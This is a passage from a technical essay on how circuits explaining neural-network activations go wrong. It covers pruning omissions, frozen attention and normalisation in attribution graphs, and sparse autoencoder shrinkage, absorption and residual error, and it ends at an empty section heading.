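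A plot of the average error in the activation against the predicted *pre-activation* shows the bias. Plotting against the predicted activation instead would put all inputs below the threshold into a single group at zero. For ReLU, the bias appears as a hump around zero that fades on both sides, while the average error in the pre-activation stays at zero throughout.

To confirm the cause, the analyst can draw many values of the omitted inputs from other examples, compute an activation for each draw, and average the activations. For the neuron above, this gives 0.08 at f = 0.3 and 1.3 at f = 1. If the hump remains, the omitted inputs probably depend on the kept ones. The averaged prediction is correct only on average over inputs with a given f. Predicting the activation on a single input requires adding g to the circuit.

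Analysts can test whether omitted inputs cause an error by adding them back, because an error due to omission should shrink as the circuit grows. If the error stays the same size, it has another source. In *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, jacobcd52 restricted each learned feature to a few upstream features and found that the reconstruction error fell as the number of permitted connections rose. For graphs built from a language model's own neurons, the limiting case is a graph that includes every neuron, which *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives the maximum score for replacing the model's MLPs.

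### How much a pruned circuit preserves

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, measured how much of a trained convolutional image network they could remove before a chosen filter's values changed. A filter is a unit that scans an image for a pattern, and a kernel is the small grid of weights that connects one filter to a filter in the next layer. For each target filter, the researchers estimated how much removing each earlier kernel would change the target's output, then set the lowest-scoring kernels to zero without retraining the network. The score that worked best, by a small margin, multiplied a kernel's output by the target's sensitivity to that output.

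Researchers measured how well pruning preserved a target filter's outputs by taking the absolute value of the correlation between its outputs before and after pruning on 2,000 photographs. They first tested 60 filters in each of several networks, keeping between 99% and 0.1% of the kernels. Choosing kernels by scores based on the target's sensitivity preserved the outputs better than keeping the largest weights or a random set. They then pruned circuits for all 896 filters in the last three convolutional layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier. In a version trained to favour sparse weights, every filter's correlation stayed above 0.99 with about half of the kernels kept. With about 20% or fewer, the results varied increasingly from filter to filter, although some filters were well preserved at 0.1%. One circuit kept 13 of the 12,864 kernels that preceded its target, and its outputs were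 still highly correlated with the originals.

Even after the best rescaling, a correlation of 0.99 leaves 2% of the variance unexplained, so the typical remaining error is about 14% of the output's standard deviation. Hamblin and colleagues note that the original values are easy to recover from the circuit's, but this requires a fitted slope and intercept, and setting thousands of kernels to zero is likely to change both. They also chose the kernels and scored the result using the same photographs. Their formula for a filter's output stops before the nonlinear step, so the figures can include convexity bias from earlier layers but not from the target's own threshold.

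Another of their experiments shows that an omission can look harmless on one group of images but not on another. One filter in AlexNet responded both to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. As pruning increased, a circuit pruned to preserve the terrier responses lost the cylinder responses first, and a circuit pruned to preserve the cylinder responses lost the terrier responses first. When the researchers instead pruned circuits for two random halves of the mixed images, the circuits shared most of their kernels and preserved the responses to both halves equally well. Errors from this kind of omission cluster in recognisable groups of inputs, so the test for them is to score the circuit separately on groups that were not used in the pruning.

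In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) warn that the score that worked best for Hamblin and colleagues is noisy when evaluated at a single point. Their standard method averages the sensitivity over ten steps along a path from a baseline to the actual input. They used it to find groups of channels (the outputs of filters) that drive the classifications of ResNet-50, a larger image network. Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on the class "black widow" and left other classes largely unaffected. This is evidence about which channels the classification needs, and it does not update the 2022 figures on how closely a pruned circuit reproduces an activation.

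Language-model circuits involve similar pruning. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) builds attribution graphs, in which the nodes are mostly the learned features active on one prompt and the edges are their contributions to one another. With default settings, pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. On one prompt, the score for how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. The score is calculated from absolute values, so it does not show whether the omitted contributions would cancel or add up. Finding out requires summing the signed omitted contributions to each node of interest.

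### Frozen attention patterns

In an attention head, the receiving token supplies a *query* and each source token supplies a *key*. The head computes a score from each query-key pair, and the softmax function converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, called the attention pattern. This calculation is nonlinear, which makes contributions hard to separate.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this difficulty by recording the attention pattern on one prompt and treating it as a constant. They do the same with the denominators that normalisation uses to rescale the residual stream. They also replace the MLPs with transcoders to make a *replacement model*, then add back the transcoders' errors on that prompt as constants. The resulting *local* replacement model exactly matches the original model's activations and outputs on the prompt. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026),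 which uses the same construction, the direct effects between features are also exact, but they leave out the features' influence on attention patterns.

The match on the original prompt holds by construction, so zero residual error there is not evidence that the explanation is right. Errors appear when the same frozen numbers are applied to another input. Suppose a head reads from two tokens. The first carries a signal v and has a score of v/2, while the second carries nothing and has a score of 0. When v is 4, the first token's weight is 0.88, and the head adds 3.5 to a later neuron's pre-activation. If v falls to 2, the frozen weight gives 1.8, but the true weight has dropped to 0.73 and the true contribution is 1.5. If v rises to 6, the frozen weight gives 5.3, but the true contribution is 5.7. The frozen weight therefore overestimates the contribution when v falls below its original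 value and underestimates it when v rises above it.

In real prompts, attention can switch from one token to another, which causes much larger errors. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph links features for the earlier "Sally" directly to the output. It omits the key step, in which the model attends to "Sally" because that token followed an earlier "Aunt". Researchers call this kind of pattern completion *induction*.

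Their second example is a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to features on the tokens after the letter B in the question, but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. If the analyst moved 1945 to option C and kept the frozen attention pattern, the graph's calculations would still use information from the old position. Ameisen and colleagues found that this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

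A frozen attention pattern can also make an important word look irrelevant. In the graph for a prompt where the model completes the acronym of the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had minimal influence on the output. The researchers suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where the model attends.

The sign of this error is therefore a circuit that is accurate on its original prompt but fails when names, options or word order change. To confirm the cause, the analyst can record the true attention pattern on the new prompt and insert it into the circuit in place of the frozen one, leaving everything else unchanged. If the error disappears, the circuit correctly described what information the heads move but not how they choose which positions to read from.

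A graph built from a single prompt also omits features that are inactive on that prompt but matter on others. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar people and things suppress them. On a question about Michael Jordan, the suppressed features are inactive, so the graph leaves them out by default. A circuit taken from that graph therefore lacks features that matter on a question about the invented "Michael Batkin". Comparing two such prompts and including every feature active on either one reveals the omission.

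### Frozen normalisation and other constants

Freezing the normalisation denominator produces a different pattern of errors. Suppose the residual stream consists of two numbers, 3 and 4, and normalisation divides each by their joint length, √(3² + 4²) = 5. A neuron that reads only the first number receives 0.6. If the first number rises to 6 on another input, the denominator frozen at 5 gives 1.2, but the true length is 7.2 and the neuron receives 0.83. If the first number instead stays at 3 and the second rises to 8, the frozen prediction remains 0.6 while the true value falls to 0.35, even though the neuron does not read the second number.

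All units that read the same normalised stream at the same token share one denominator, so freezing it multiplies all their predictions, before any bias, by the same wrong factor. An omitted input affects each unit according to that unit's own weight on it. The analyst can therefore check whether the predictions are all off by the same factor, then substitute the true denominator from the new input and see whether the errors vanish. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen denominators caused errors in their local replacement model, because changes to its features had effects that matched the original model's better in direction than in size. They froze attention in both models for that comparison, so the attention patterns cannot be the cause.

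*ADAG* (2026), an automated system for building and describing attribution graphs from neurons, treats more steps as constants. When tracing contributions, it blocks the paths through queries and keys and replaces each neuron's nonlinear function with a constant multiplier taken from a single input. A ReLU neuron with a pre-activation of 2 gets a multiplier of 1, and one with a pre-activation of −0.5 gets a multiplier of 0. The circuit therefore predicts that the second neuron will stay inactive however its inputs change, although raising its pre-activation by 0.6 would activate it. These errors again concentrate near the threshold, but they affect individual inputs and do not depend on averaging. Recomputing the nonlinear function on the new input should remove them.

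### Including attention in the circuit

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain where heads attend. Before softmax, an attention score is a sum over pairs of features, one at the receiving token and one at the source token. The researchers list the pairs that contribute most to the score and calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph.

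They applied the method to the two prompts that the earlier graphs had failed to explain. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads both attended to names in general and matched features specific to the names of aunts and uncles. On the multiple-choice question, the heads attended more to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. Changing these features changed the model's answers as expected, but error nodes hid most of the computation that produced the "correct answer" feature.

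The pairs explain a head's scores but only part of its attention pattern, because softmax makes each token's weight depend on the scores of all the tokens. In the two-token example, raising the second token's score from 0 to 2 would lower the first token's weight from 0.88 to 0.5 without changing the first token's score. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the other tokens' scores, but have no automatic way to find which of those tokens matter.

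When they replaced attention layers with learned components or added sparse autoencoders on the layers' outputs, errors accumulated in the residual stream until error nodes dominated the graphs. They reduced this problem by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream itself at every layer, but this made contributions through the MLP layers nonlinear again.

The research team OpenMOSS includes attention in the replacement model. Its method, Lorsa, replaces an attention layer with thousands of simpler heads, only a few of them active at a time. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced Lorsa a few months before Kamath and colleagues published their work. In February 2026, OpenMOSS combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls Complete Replacement Models. By April, the public website Neuronpedia could generate circuit graphs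 from these models for the language model Qwen3-1.7B, as described in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026). The graphs show attention units as separate nodes and list the feature pairs that contribute most to each unit's attention.

Lorsa is a learned approximation, so a Complete Replacement Model only imperfectly explains the routing step that the circuit would otherwise leave unexplained. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* keeps the original heads and splits the space where queries and keys interact into a few interpretable components. Attention scores are high when a query and a key align within one of these components.

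Another option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) continues a model's training so that its heads use fewer connections. On ten attribution graphs, the retrained model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs than GPT-2 to account for 90% of the contributions. The resulting circuit describes the retrained model, and applying it to the original would require a separate comparison.

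The frozen graph provides a baseline for whichever approach an analyst uses. On the multiple-choice prompt, the analyst can reorder the options, let the new circuit compute its own attention weights, and compare its residual errors with those of the frozen version. If the new circuit's routing is right, its prediction should change to match 1945's new position. If the errors are no smaller, the added attention nodes may describe the original prompt without capturing how the model determines where to attend.

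## Errors from learned feature dictionaries

A circuit built from a feature dictionary has a further source of error, because the dictionary only approximates the network. Adding more features to the graph reduces omissions, but even a graph with every active feature still has error nodes, which represent what the dictionary fails to reconstruct. How much these nodes undermine an explanation depends on what they contain. Part of the error comes from how the dictionary is trained, and a better design removes it. Another part consists of features that a larger dictionary would contain. There is also evidence that some error remains that neither a better design nor a larger dictionary would remove.

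### Shrinkage

The standard sparse autoencoder penalises the size of its feature activations, which makes them too small. Let x be the true size of a feature on some input and a the size the dictionary gives it. If the feature's direction has a fixed length, training minimises

(x − a)² + ka,

where k sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative with respect to a is −2(x − a) + k, which is zero at a = x − k/2. For x = 1 and k = 0.2, the best value is 0.9. The loss there is 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, while the correct value of 1 costs 0.20.

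The reduction is 0.1 whatever the size of the activation, so 5 becomes 4.9 and 0.3 becomes 0.2, while anything up to 0.1 becomes 0. Each error is small, but they all have the same sign. If 20 active features feed a later feature through connections of 0.5, the predicted pre-activation is 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.0 too low. If the connections are −0.5, it is 1.0 too high.

Newer designs avoid penalising size. A TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. A JumpReLU autoencoder sets activations below a learned threshold to zero and applies the same penalty to every active feature, whatever its size. If that penalty is 0.04, keeping a feature of size x exactly adds 0.04 to the loss, and dropping it adds x². The dictionary therefore keeps a feature of size 0.3 intact and drops one of size 0.1. A gated autoencoder decides which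 features are active in one step and estimates their sizes in another, and applies the size penalty only to the first step.

Reconstructions from these designs can still be too short. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found that activation vectors rebuilt by Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders, were about 10% shorter than the originals (length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries). Omission could cause this without any shrinkage. If a dictionary misses 19% of the squared length, and the missing part is perpendicular to the rest, the reconstruction has √0.81 = 0.9 of the original length even though every feature in it has the right size. An analyst can distinguish omission from shrinkage by regressing the true activations on the reconstructions. Omission of this kind gives a slope of 1, and a uniform 10% shrinkage gives 1.11.

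Overlap between features also shrinks them, whatever the penalty. In the two-feature example of superposition, the network stores only the difference between the features. Values of 1 and 0.4 are therefore stored as 0.6, and the dictionary recovers the first feature as 0.6 and the second as 0. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that, if activations are linear mixtures of true features, a standard dictionary shrinks some features and loses others unless the true features are extremely rare.

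Rarity helps because a feature that is active alone has no interference from other features. With 1,000 independent features, each active on one input in a million, inputs with two active features are about 2,000 times rarer than inputs with one. If each feature is active on one input in 100, an average input contains ten. As a remedy, Cui and colleagues reweight the training loss so that dimensions mixing several features count for less. In real models they do not know which dimensions these are, so they rely on proxies such as variance. The analysis also assumes superposition, an assumption not everyone shares.

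### Missing, split and absorbed features

A dictionary of limited size learns common features before rare ones. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark cite earlier work showing that dictionaries acquire features for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods predictably, based on how often each one occurs. If a dictionary has a feature for iron but none for hafnium, then on a prompt about hafnium, the part of the activation that identifies the element goes into the error node, and the circuit under-predicts any later feature that depends on it. These errors cluster by topic, so an analyst can find them by grouping inputs the same way.

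Larger dictionaries can also lower total reconstruction error while making circuit explanations narrower, because they split features that smaller dictionaries keep whole. A small dictionary might have one feature for chemical elements, where a larger one has separate features for metals and gases. With the larger dictionary, a circuit taken from one prompt about iron contains only the metals feature, so it predicts too little activation on a prompt about helium.

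Absorption is harder to detect because it may leave no reconstruction error. Its symptom is a general rule that fails on a few specific words. Suppose the activation on the word "snake" is the sum of two directions, one for words beginning with S and one for snakes. A dictionary can represent both with one active feature instead of two by building the S direction into its snake feature. The reconstruction is still exact, but the general S feature is inactive on this word. A later neuron that reads the S direction with weight 0.5 still receives 0.5, but the graph attributes it to the snake feature. An analyst who thinks the neuron reads the S feature will wrongly predict 0 for "snake", and nothing in the error node will explain why.

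### Curves and dense structure

Some quantities cannot be represented along a single direction. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark point to circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama. Suppose a network stores a continuous quantity, such as the time of day, as a position on a circle of radius 1. Two perpendicular axes, each with a positive and a negative feature, can reconstruct every position exactly, but usually two features must be active. A sparser dictionary could use 12 directions, 30 degrees apart, and activate only the nearest. Its error is zero at those 12 positions and largest halfway between them, at sin 15° = 0.26. The squared error averages 2.3% of the squared length, compared with 18% for four directions with only the nearest active. Plotted against the time of day, the error forms evenly spaced bumps.

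Sparse codes also struggle with anything that is present on nearly every input and spread over many dimensions. A fixed set of 60 directions can capture only 3% of a component spread evenly over 2,000 dimensions. Picking the best 60 for each input from a large dictionary raises the share but still leaves most of the component out. This may matter in practice. According to *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao and others found that the error falls with dictionary size as a power law plus a constant:

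error ≈ A × (number of features)^(−p) + C.

The first term approaches zero as the dictionary grows, leaving C. Gao and others speculated that C reflects denser structure in the activations, which might have no more pattern than random noise.

### Predicting a dictionary's error

If the error contains missing features, much of it should be predictable from the activation itself. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark tested this on 329 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, from the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections. They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through the models and discarded the early tokens of each passage, which are easier for dictionaries to reconstruct. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of the roughly 247,000 remaining activations and measured R-squared on the other 97,000.

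The first regression predicted the squared length of the error and explained 70% to 95% of the variance, although the figure was lower in the first few layers and dropped steeply in the last few. Simpler predictors, such as token identity, the number of active features or the length of the activation vector, did much worse, except that token identity did better in the first few layers. The second regression predicted the whole error vector, which is harder, and explained 15% to 72% of the variance.

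A linear function can predict the squared length of the error when the error is a sum of perpendicular features that are each either off or on at a fixed size. Suppose the error consists of two such features, one with size 2 when active and the other with size 3. The squared length is 0, 4, 9 or 13, depending on which are active. Multiplying the first feature's value by 2 and the second's by 3, then adding the results, gives the same four numbers. The match is less exact when sizes vary or features overlap. We would therefore expect the length to be predictable if the error were mostly a sum of sparse, nearly perpendicular features that the dictionary has not learned.

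Shrinkage could also make the error vector predictable, since a uniform 10% shortfall is 0.1 times the activation. If shrinkage were the only cause, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The measured value was about 0.5, so shrinkage alone does not explain the predictability.

Engels, Riggs and Tegmark then divided the error into a linear part, which a regression on the activation predicts, and a nonlinear part, which it doesn't. A missing feature contributes to the linear part, because projecting the activation onto the feature's direction gives its size. A learned feature with a threshold contributes mostly to the nonlinear part. Suppose a feature's size is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the dictionary sets it to zero whenever it is below 0.2. The error then equals the feature's size below 0.2 and is zero above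 it, so a linear fit to the feature's size explains only 28% of the error's variance.

In the middle layers studied most closely, with the number of active features held fixed, the linear part of the error shrank as the dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as a fraction of the activation's variance. A small dictionary's squared error on each token, multiplied by the same constant for every token, predicted a much larger dictionary's error well, so the larger dictionary mostly failed on the same tokens. Switching to a larger dictionary will therefore probably not improve a circuit much on the inputs where it does worst.

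To explain these results, they proposed that the error is the sum of missing features, dense structure, and *introduced error*, which the dictionary creates through its imperfect estimates of the features it has learned. They suggested that the linear part is mostly missing features and dense structure, and the nonlinear part mostly introduced error. Consistent with this, the length of the nonlinear part was harder to predict than that of the linear part. A new dictionary trained on the nonlinear part also left more variance unexplained than one trained on the linear part (59% against 54%), and the features it learned were about 5 percentage points harder to describe in words.

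They also ran a synthetic test with a known answer. They passed a dictionary's reconstructions back through the dictionary as if they were activations, and added noise either to the inputs, to imitate dense structure, or to the outputs, to imitate introduced error. Their estimate of dense structure had a correlation of 0.98 with the input noise, and their estimate of introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the output noise.

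These tests support the division but don't settle what the nonlinear part is. The differences between the two newly trained dictionaries are modest. Adding noise to the inputs slightly raised the estimate of introduced error, with a correlation of 0.14, so some of what looks like introduced error may be the network's own structure. The test did not work as expected when the synthetic activations were built from random directions instead of dictionary features. The prediction that the nonlinear part will stay constant extends a trend from middle layers to dictionaries that nobody had trained. In the other layers examined, the nonlinear part fell somewhat as dictionary size increased.

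Two attempts to reduce the nonlinear error had limited success. Choosing the active features with a slower, more accurate procedure cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Dictionary reconstructions of earlier network components predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error. The reconstruction at the same location predicted half of it, but Engels, Riggs and Tegmark warn that this figure may be misleading because the nonlinear error is partly calculated from that reconstruction.

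*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) gives some independent support to the idea that dictionaries miss some features. It compares dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B trained only on clinical text with the general-purpose ones in Gemma Scope. The clinical dictionaries left a smaller error, and a linear function of the activation could predict less of it. A general dictionary has to divide its features among all subjects, so its error contains specialised features that a dictionary trained on the relevant subject captures. A domain-specific dictionary is worth trying when a regression predicts much of the error on the inputs a circuit covers. If the regression predicts little, more features are less likely to help.

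### Whether the errors are unusually harmful

In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that dictionary errors change a model's output more than random errors of the same size. He replaced activations in GPT-2 small either with their dictionary reconstructions or with random points at the same distance from the original. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's next-token probabilities about 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Shrinkage did not explain the difference, because changing only the activation's length to match the reconstruction's had almost no effect. The result suggested that dictionaries make errors in directions to which the model is especially sensitive.

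The random point turned out to be a weak comparison. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a model may be insensitive to the directions in which its activations vary little. If only 100 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions affected the output, a perturbation in a random direction would have about √(100/768) = 36% of its length in those 100. *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) found that perturbations in directions drawn evenly from the whole space affected the output much less than perturbations in directions drawn to match the variation of real activations. The paper studied how a model's output changes as one moves away from a real activation, rather than testing dictionaries, and found a plateau on which the output hardly changes, followed by a rise.

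They also reported that moving towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving towards a synthetic one with matching statistics. This comparison was flawed too, because the direction towards another activation is that activation minus the current one, so moving along it partly erases the current activation. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, showed that this subtraction increases the effect. They introduced a baseline that avoids it, the difference between two activations other than the current one, and the gap between real and synthetic directions nearly vanished. Heimersheim later added a note to the earlier post saying he was less confident in that result.

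Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's experiment on about 2 million tokens. The reconstructions still changed the output much more than the evenly random points did, but their effect was generally closer to that of the new baseline. In layer 6, the two had nearly the same effect. Other layers varied considerably, and Lee and Heimersheim say questions remain about why. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark write that the effect "disappears" under the new baseline, which is a stronger claim than the layer-by-layer results support.

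Dictionary errors are still harmful even where they do no more damage than the new baseline. The baseline changes the activation in the ways that real differences between inputs do, and if features are directions, such a change is a combination of features. An error that does as much damage as this baseline is therefore about as harmful as a typical meaningful change of the same size, as one would expect if the error consisted largely of missing features. Whether the damage matters to a particular circuit depends on which behaviour the circuit is meant to explain, and has to be tested with an intervention.

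The length of an error is a poor guide to how much it affects the model's output. Lee and Heimersheim also tested end-to-end dictionaries, which are trained to preserve the model's output instead of only the activation. These typically have large reconstruction errors that have little effect on the output. When they artificially lengthened the errors, the effect stayed low until a length of about 50 and then jumped. For comparison, the average distance between two activations is about 82. An end-to-end dictionary can leave a larger fraction of variance unexplained than an ordinary one even though it preserves more of what the model uses.

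A plain list of features may also omit some of the structure of real activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from dictionary features. These behaved more like real activations when their features matched the statistics and geometry of the features in real ones. However, they had less pronounced plateaus, the regions around an activation where small perturbations barely change the model's output. The way features occur together therefore seems to carry information that a circuit misses if it treats each active feature as a separate contribution.

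### Features of the data or of the model

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that a dictionary could reconstruct activations perfectly and still explain them wrongly. It claims that methods which study activations in isolation tend to find *features of the activations*, which describe the activations' statistics, and may not find *features of the model*, which the model uses in its computations.

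In the simplest example, a model computes a function of two inputs, x and y, and every pair (x, y) in the data lies on a complicated curve. The model treats the inputs as unrelated. A dictionary trained on its activations will find features for different parts of the curve, although nothing in the model depends on the curve.

Training for sparsity can produce the wrong features. Suppose a layer represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. A dictionary with four features can use one for each object, so that only one is active at a time. Features for colours and shapes would need two active at a time, so training favours one feature per object. A circuit built from this dictionary makes correct predictions on the four objects, although a neuron that responds to red has two connections in the graph where the model has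 one. On a red triangle, none of the four features fits, so the circuit may predict too low an activation for that neuron even though the model handles red as usual.

"Red square" and "red circle" are still concepts that a person can understand, and an analyst who knows which features to combine can recover the effect of red by adding up their connections. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that the activations alone do not show which features to combine, since the same activations are compatible with a model that does use "red square" as a unit.

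The example most relevant to measuring error is a layer of ten neurons that together approximate x². The next layer uses only one weighted sum of their activations. Training a dictionary to reconstruct the ten activations does not favour the direction that the next layer uses over the other nine. Suppose those nine hold 90% of the variance. A dictionary that reconstructs them perfectly but misses x² entirely has a fraction of variance unexplained of only 0.1, yet its reconstruction is useless to the next layer. A dictionary that reconstructs only the x² direction has a fraction of 0.9, even though it preserves everything the next layer uses.

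The post uses invented examples and presents the problem as likely, without proving that it affects trained networks. It includes some observations from practice, such as that the features a dictionary finds depend heavily on the text used to train it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, give stronger evidence that structure in the data can produce convincing features. They trained dictionaries on Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing for a dictionary to reveal.

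One random copy was the model before any training. Others replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and some of these also replaced the embeddings (the initial encodings of tokens). The control kept the trained model but gave each token a new random encoding every time it appeared, so the input had no consistent content. A language model described each sampled feature and then judged, from the description alone, whether the right tokens were marked in a passage.

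For the largest model, these description scores overlapped between the trained network and its random copies, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction accuracy was also broadly similar for the trained and random networks. The resemblance was weaker in small models, where random copies received relatively low description scores. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may contain sparse structure that a random network passes on, or that random networks may create or amplify such structure.

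One measure, the range of tokens a feature responds to, did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract things. In the random networks, features at every depth mostly responded to one token or a few. The dictionaries for trained models therefore do capture something learned in training, but the usual scores do not measure it. Shi and colleagues report a related result about training the dictionaries themselves. Autoencoders whose feature directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

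An analyst can use the same control on a circuit. If a dictionary trained on a random copy of the network yields an error as small as the original dictionary's, the small error is weak evidence about the mechanism. A feature's effect on later computation is better evidence. For the same reason, Apollo Research favours methods that include information about how the model uses its activations, such as transcoders and end-to-end dictionaries, although it doubts that current versions solve all the examples in its post. It also mentions decomposing the weights directly, without decomposing the activations first.

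### Circuits without a dictionary

Another way to avoid dictionary error is to build the circuit from the model's own neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compared circuits of MLP activations with circuits of dictionary features. If neuron circuits need no more nodes than feature circuits, there is less reason to accept dictionary error.

Arora and colleagues made this comparison in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, using four types of sentence. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should choose "have" over "has". For each type, they ranked the components using 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuit on 40 other pairs. They reported both faithfulness and *completeness*, which is measured by ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. A complete circuit should score 0, because the rest of the model can't do the task without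 it.

The comparison between neurons and dictionary features depended on how components were ranked. With integrated gradients, a standard method that averages a component's sensitivity along a path between two inputs, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits. A second method, RelP, calculates sensitivities in a version of the model with its nonlinear steps frozen. It needs one backward pass through the network, compared with ten for the version of integrated gradients tested. With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons were almost perfectly faithful and complete, which closed the gap. The dictionary circuits had an advantage in this comparison because they could include error nodes, which carry what the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Neurons were also competitive with dictionary features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

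Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections in the graph to exceed 80% faithfulness. The mechanism is therefore sparse in neurons but much less sparse in connections, which an explanation would also have to describe.

Their second test used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which earlier work had traced with a dictionary-based replacement model. The method found 257 neurons with high scores on this prompt. The researchers selected 23 of them by hand, using automatically written descriptions, and sorted them into groups such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's description. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example,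 made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

This is good evidence that the selected neurons play the roles assigned to them, but the other 234 neurons, which the method also ranked as important, remain unexplained. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group and describe them. A separate difficulty is that a single description may not cover what each neuron does.

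Removing the dictionary leaves the other sources of error in place. Neurons outside the circuit need reference values, so omissions and the convexity bias can still occur. RelP treats attention patterns as constants when it assigns credit, so a neuron graph does not explain why a head attends where it does.

Arora and colleagues also found dense structure, with 12 neurons appearing in their circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. They removed these neurons by hand because the neurons seemed to carry no task-specific information. Holding such a neuron at its average causes little error if its activation is nearly constant across inputs, but if its activation varies, leaving it out produces an error that recurs across every task. Because the 12 neurons are identified, an analyst can check for this error by regressing the circuit's residual error on their activations.

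## Errors from the rule or description given to a neuron

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that circuits of raw neurons can be about as small as circuits of dictionary features, but a list of neurons explains little until someone describes what each one does. The description may be a program, a formula or a sentence. It implies an activation for every input, and that value will be wrong wherever the description is incomplete or false. Restoring pruned connections does not correct these errors, because the prediction no longer uses the network's own weights, so the analyst has to find a better description.

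### Curve detectors written by hand

The rule for the curve detectors of InceptionV1 is unusually detailed. It is an artificial copy of the detectors, with weights that researchers set by hand. Olah wrote a small Python program to fill in the weights, and Cammarata extended it. The copy has hundreds of neurons across five layers, which build up from lines and edges to curves.

Building such a copy tests understanding more strictly than ablation does. A pruned circuit keeps the trained weights, so it can predict an activation well for reasons its discoverer doesn't understand, whereas the copy contains only what its makers understood well enough to write down.

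In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the artificial and natural neurons on computer-drawn curves of many radii and orientations, and the artificial neurons approximated the natural ones across that range. Unlike photographs, drawings let researchers vary one property at a time. But the rule also describes radius and orientation, so this comparison cannot reveal an error that depends on anything else in the picture.

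The same team's study of the natural neurons suggests where such errors could arise. The simplest rule for a curve detector is a bell-shaped response, strongest at one orientation and weaker as the curve turns away from it. Real detectors depart from this rule in several ways. They respond to a wider range of orientations when the curve is tight, because a tight curve contains more orientations, so a bell of fixed width would under-predict their response to tight curves. They respond weakly to angles and straight edges. They also respond to short lines perpendicular to the curve, like the spokes of a wheel, though the researchers could not determine why. Barely visible changes in a drawing can also shift the activation by several standard deviations. Any smooth rule misses these jumps, and the resulting errors look random when plotted against the prediction.

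It can also be hard to decide whether the rule applies to a photograph. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations of the neuron under study, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way. When the neuron was strongly active, the image reliably showed a curve. But the neuron is usually inactive or only weakly active, and its many weak activations sum to a substantial amount. Curves and imperfect curves together supplied 55% of the neuron's total activation.

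The description "this neuron detects curves" leaves 45% of the activation unexplained when a person labels the images, but some of that is the labeller's error. Highlighting the parts of each image that drove the neuron showed subtle curves in many images labelled as unrelated. When a person or a language model applies a rule, the residual error comes from both the rule itself and the judgement of when it holds.

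### Scoring a sentence by simulation

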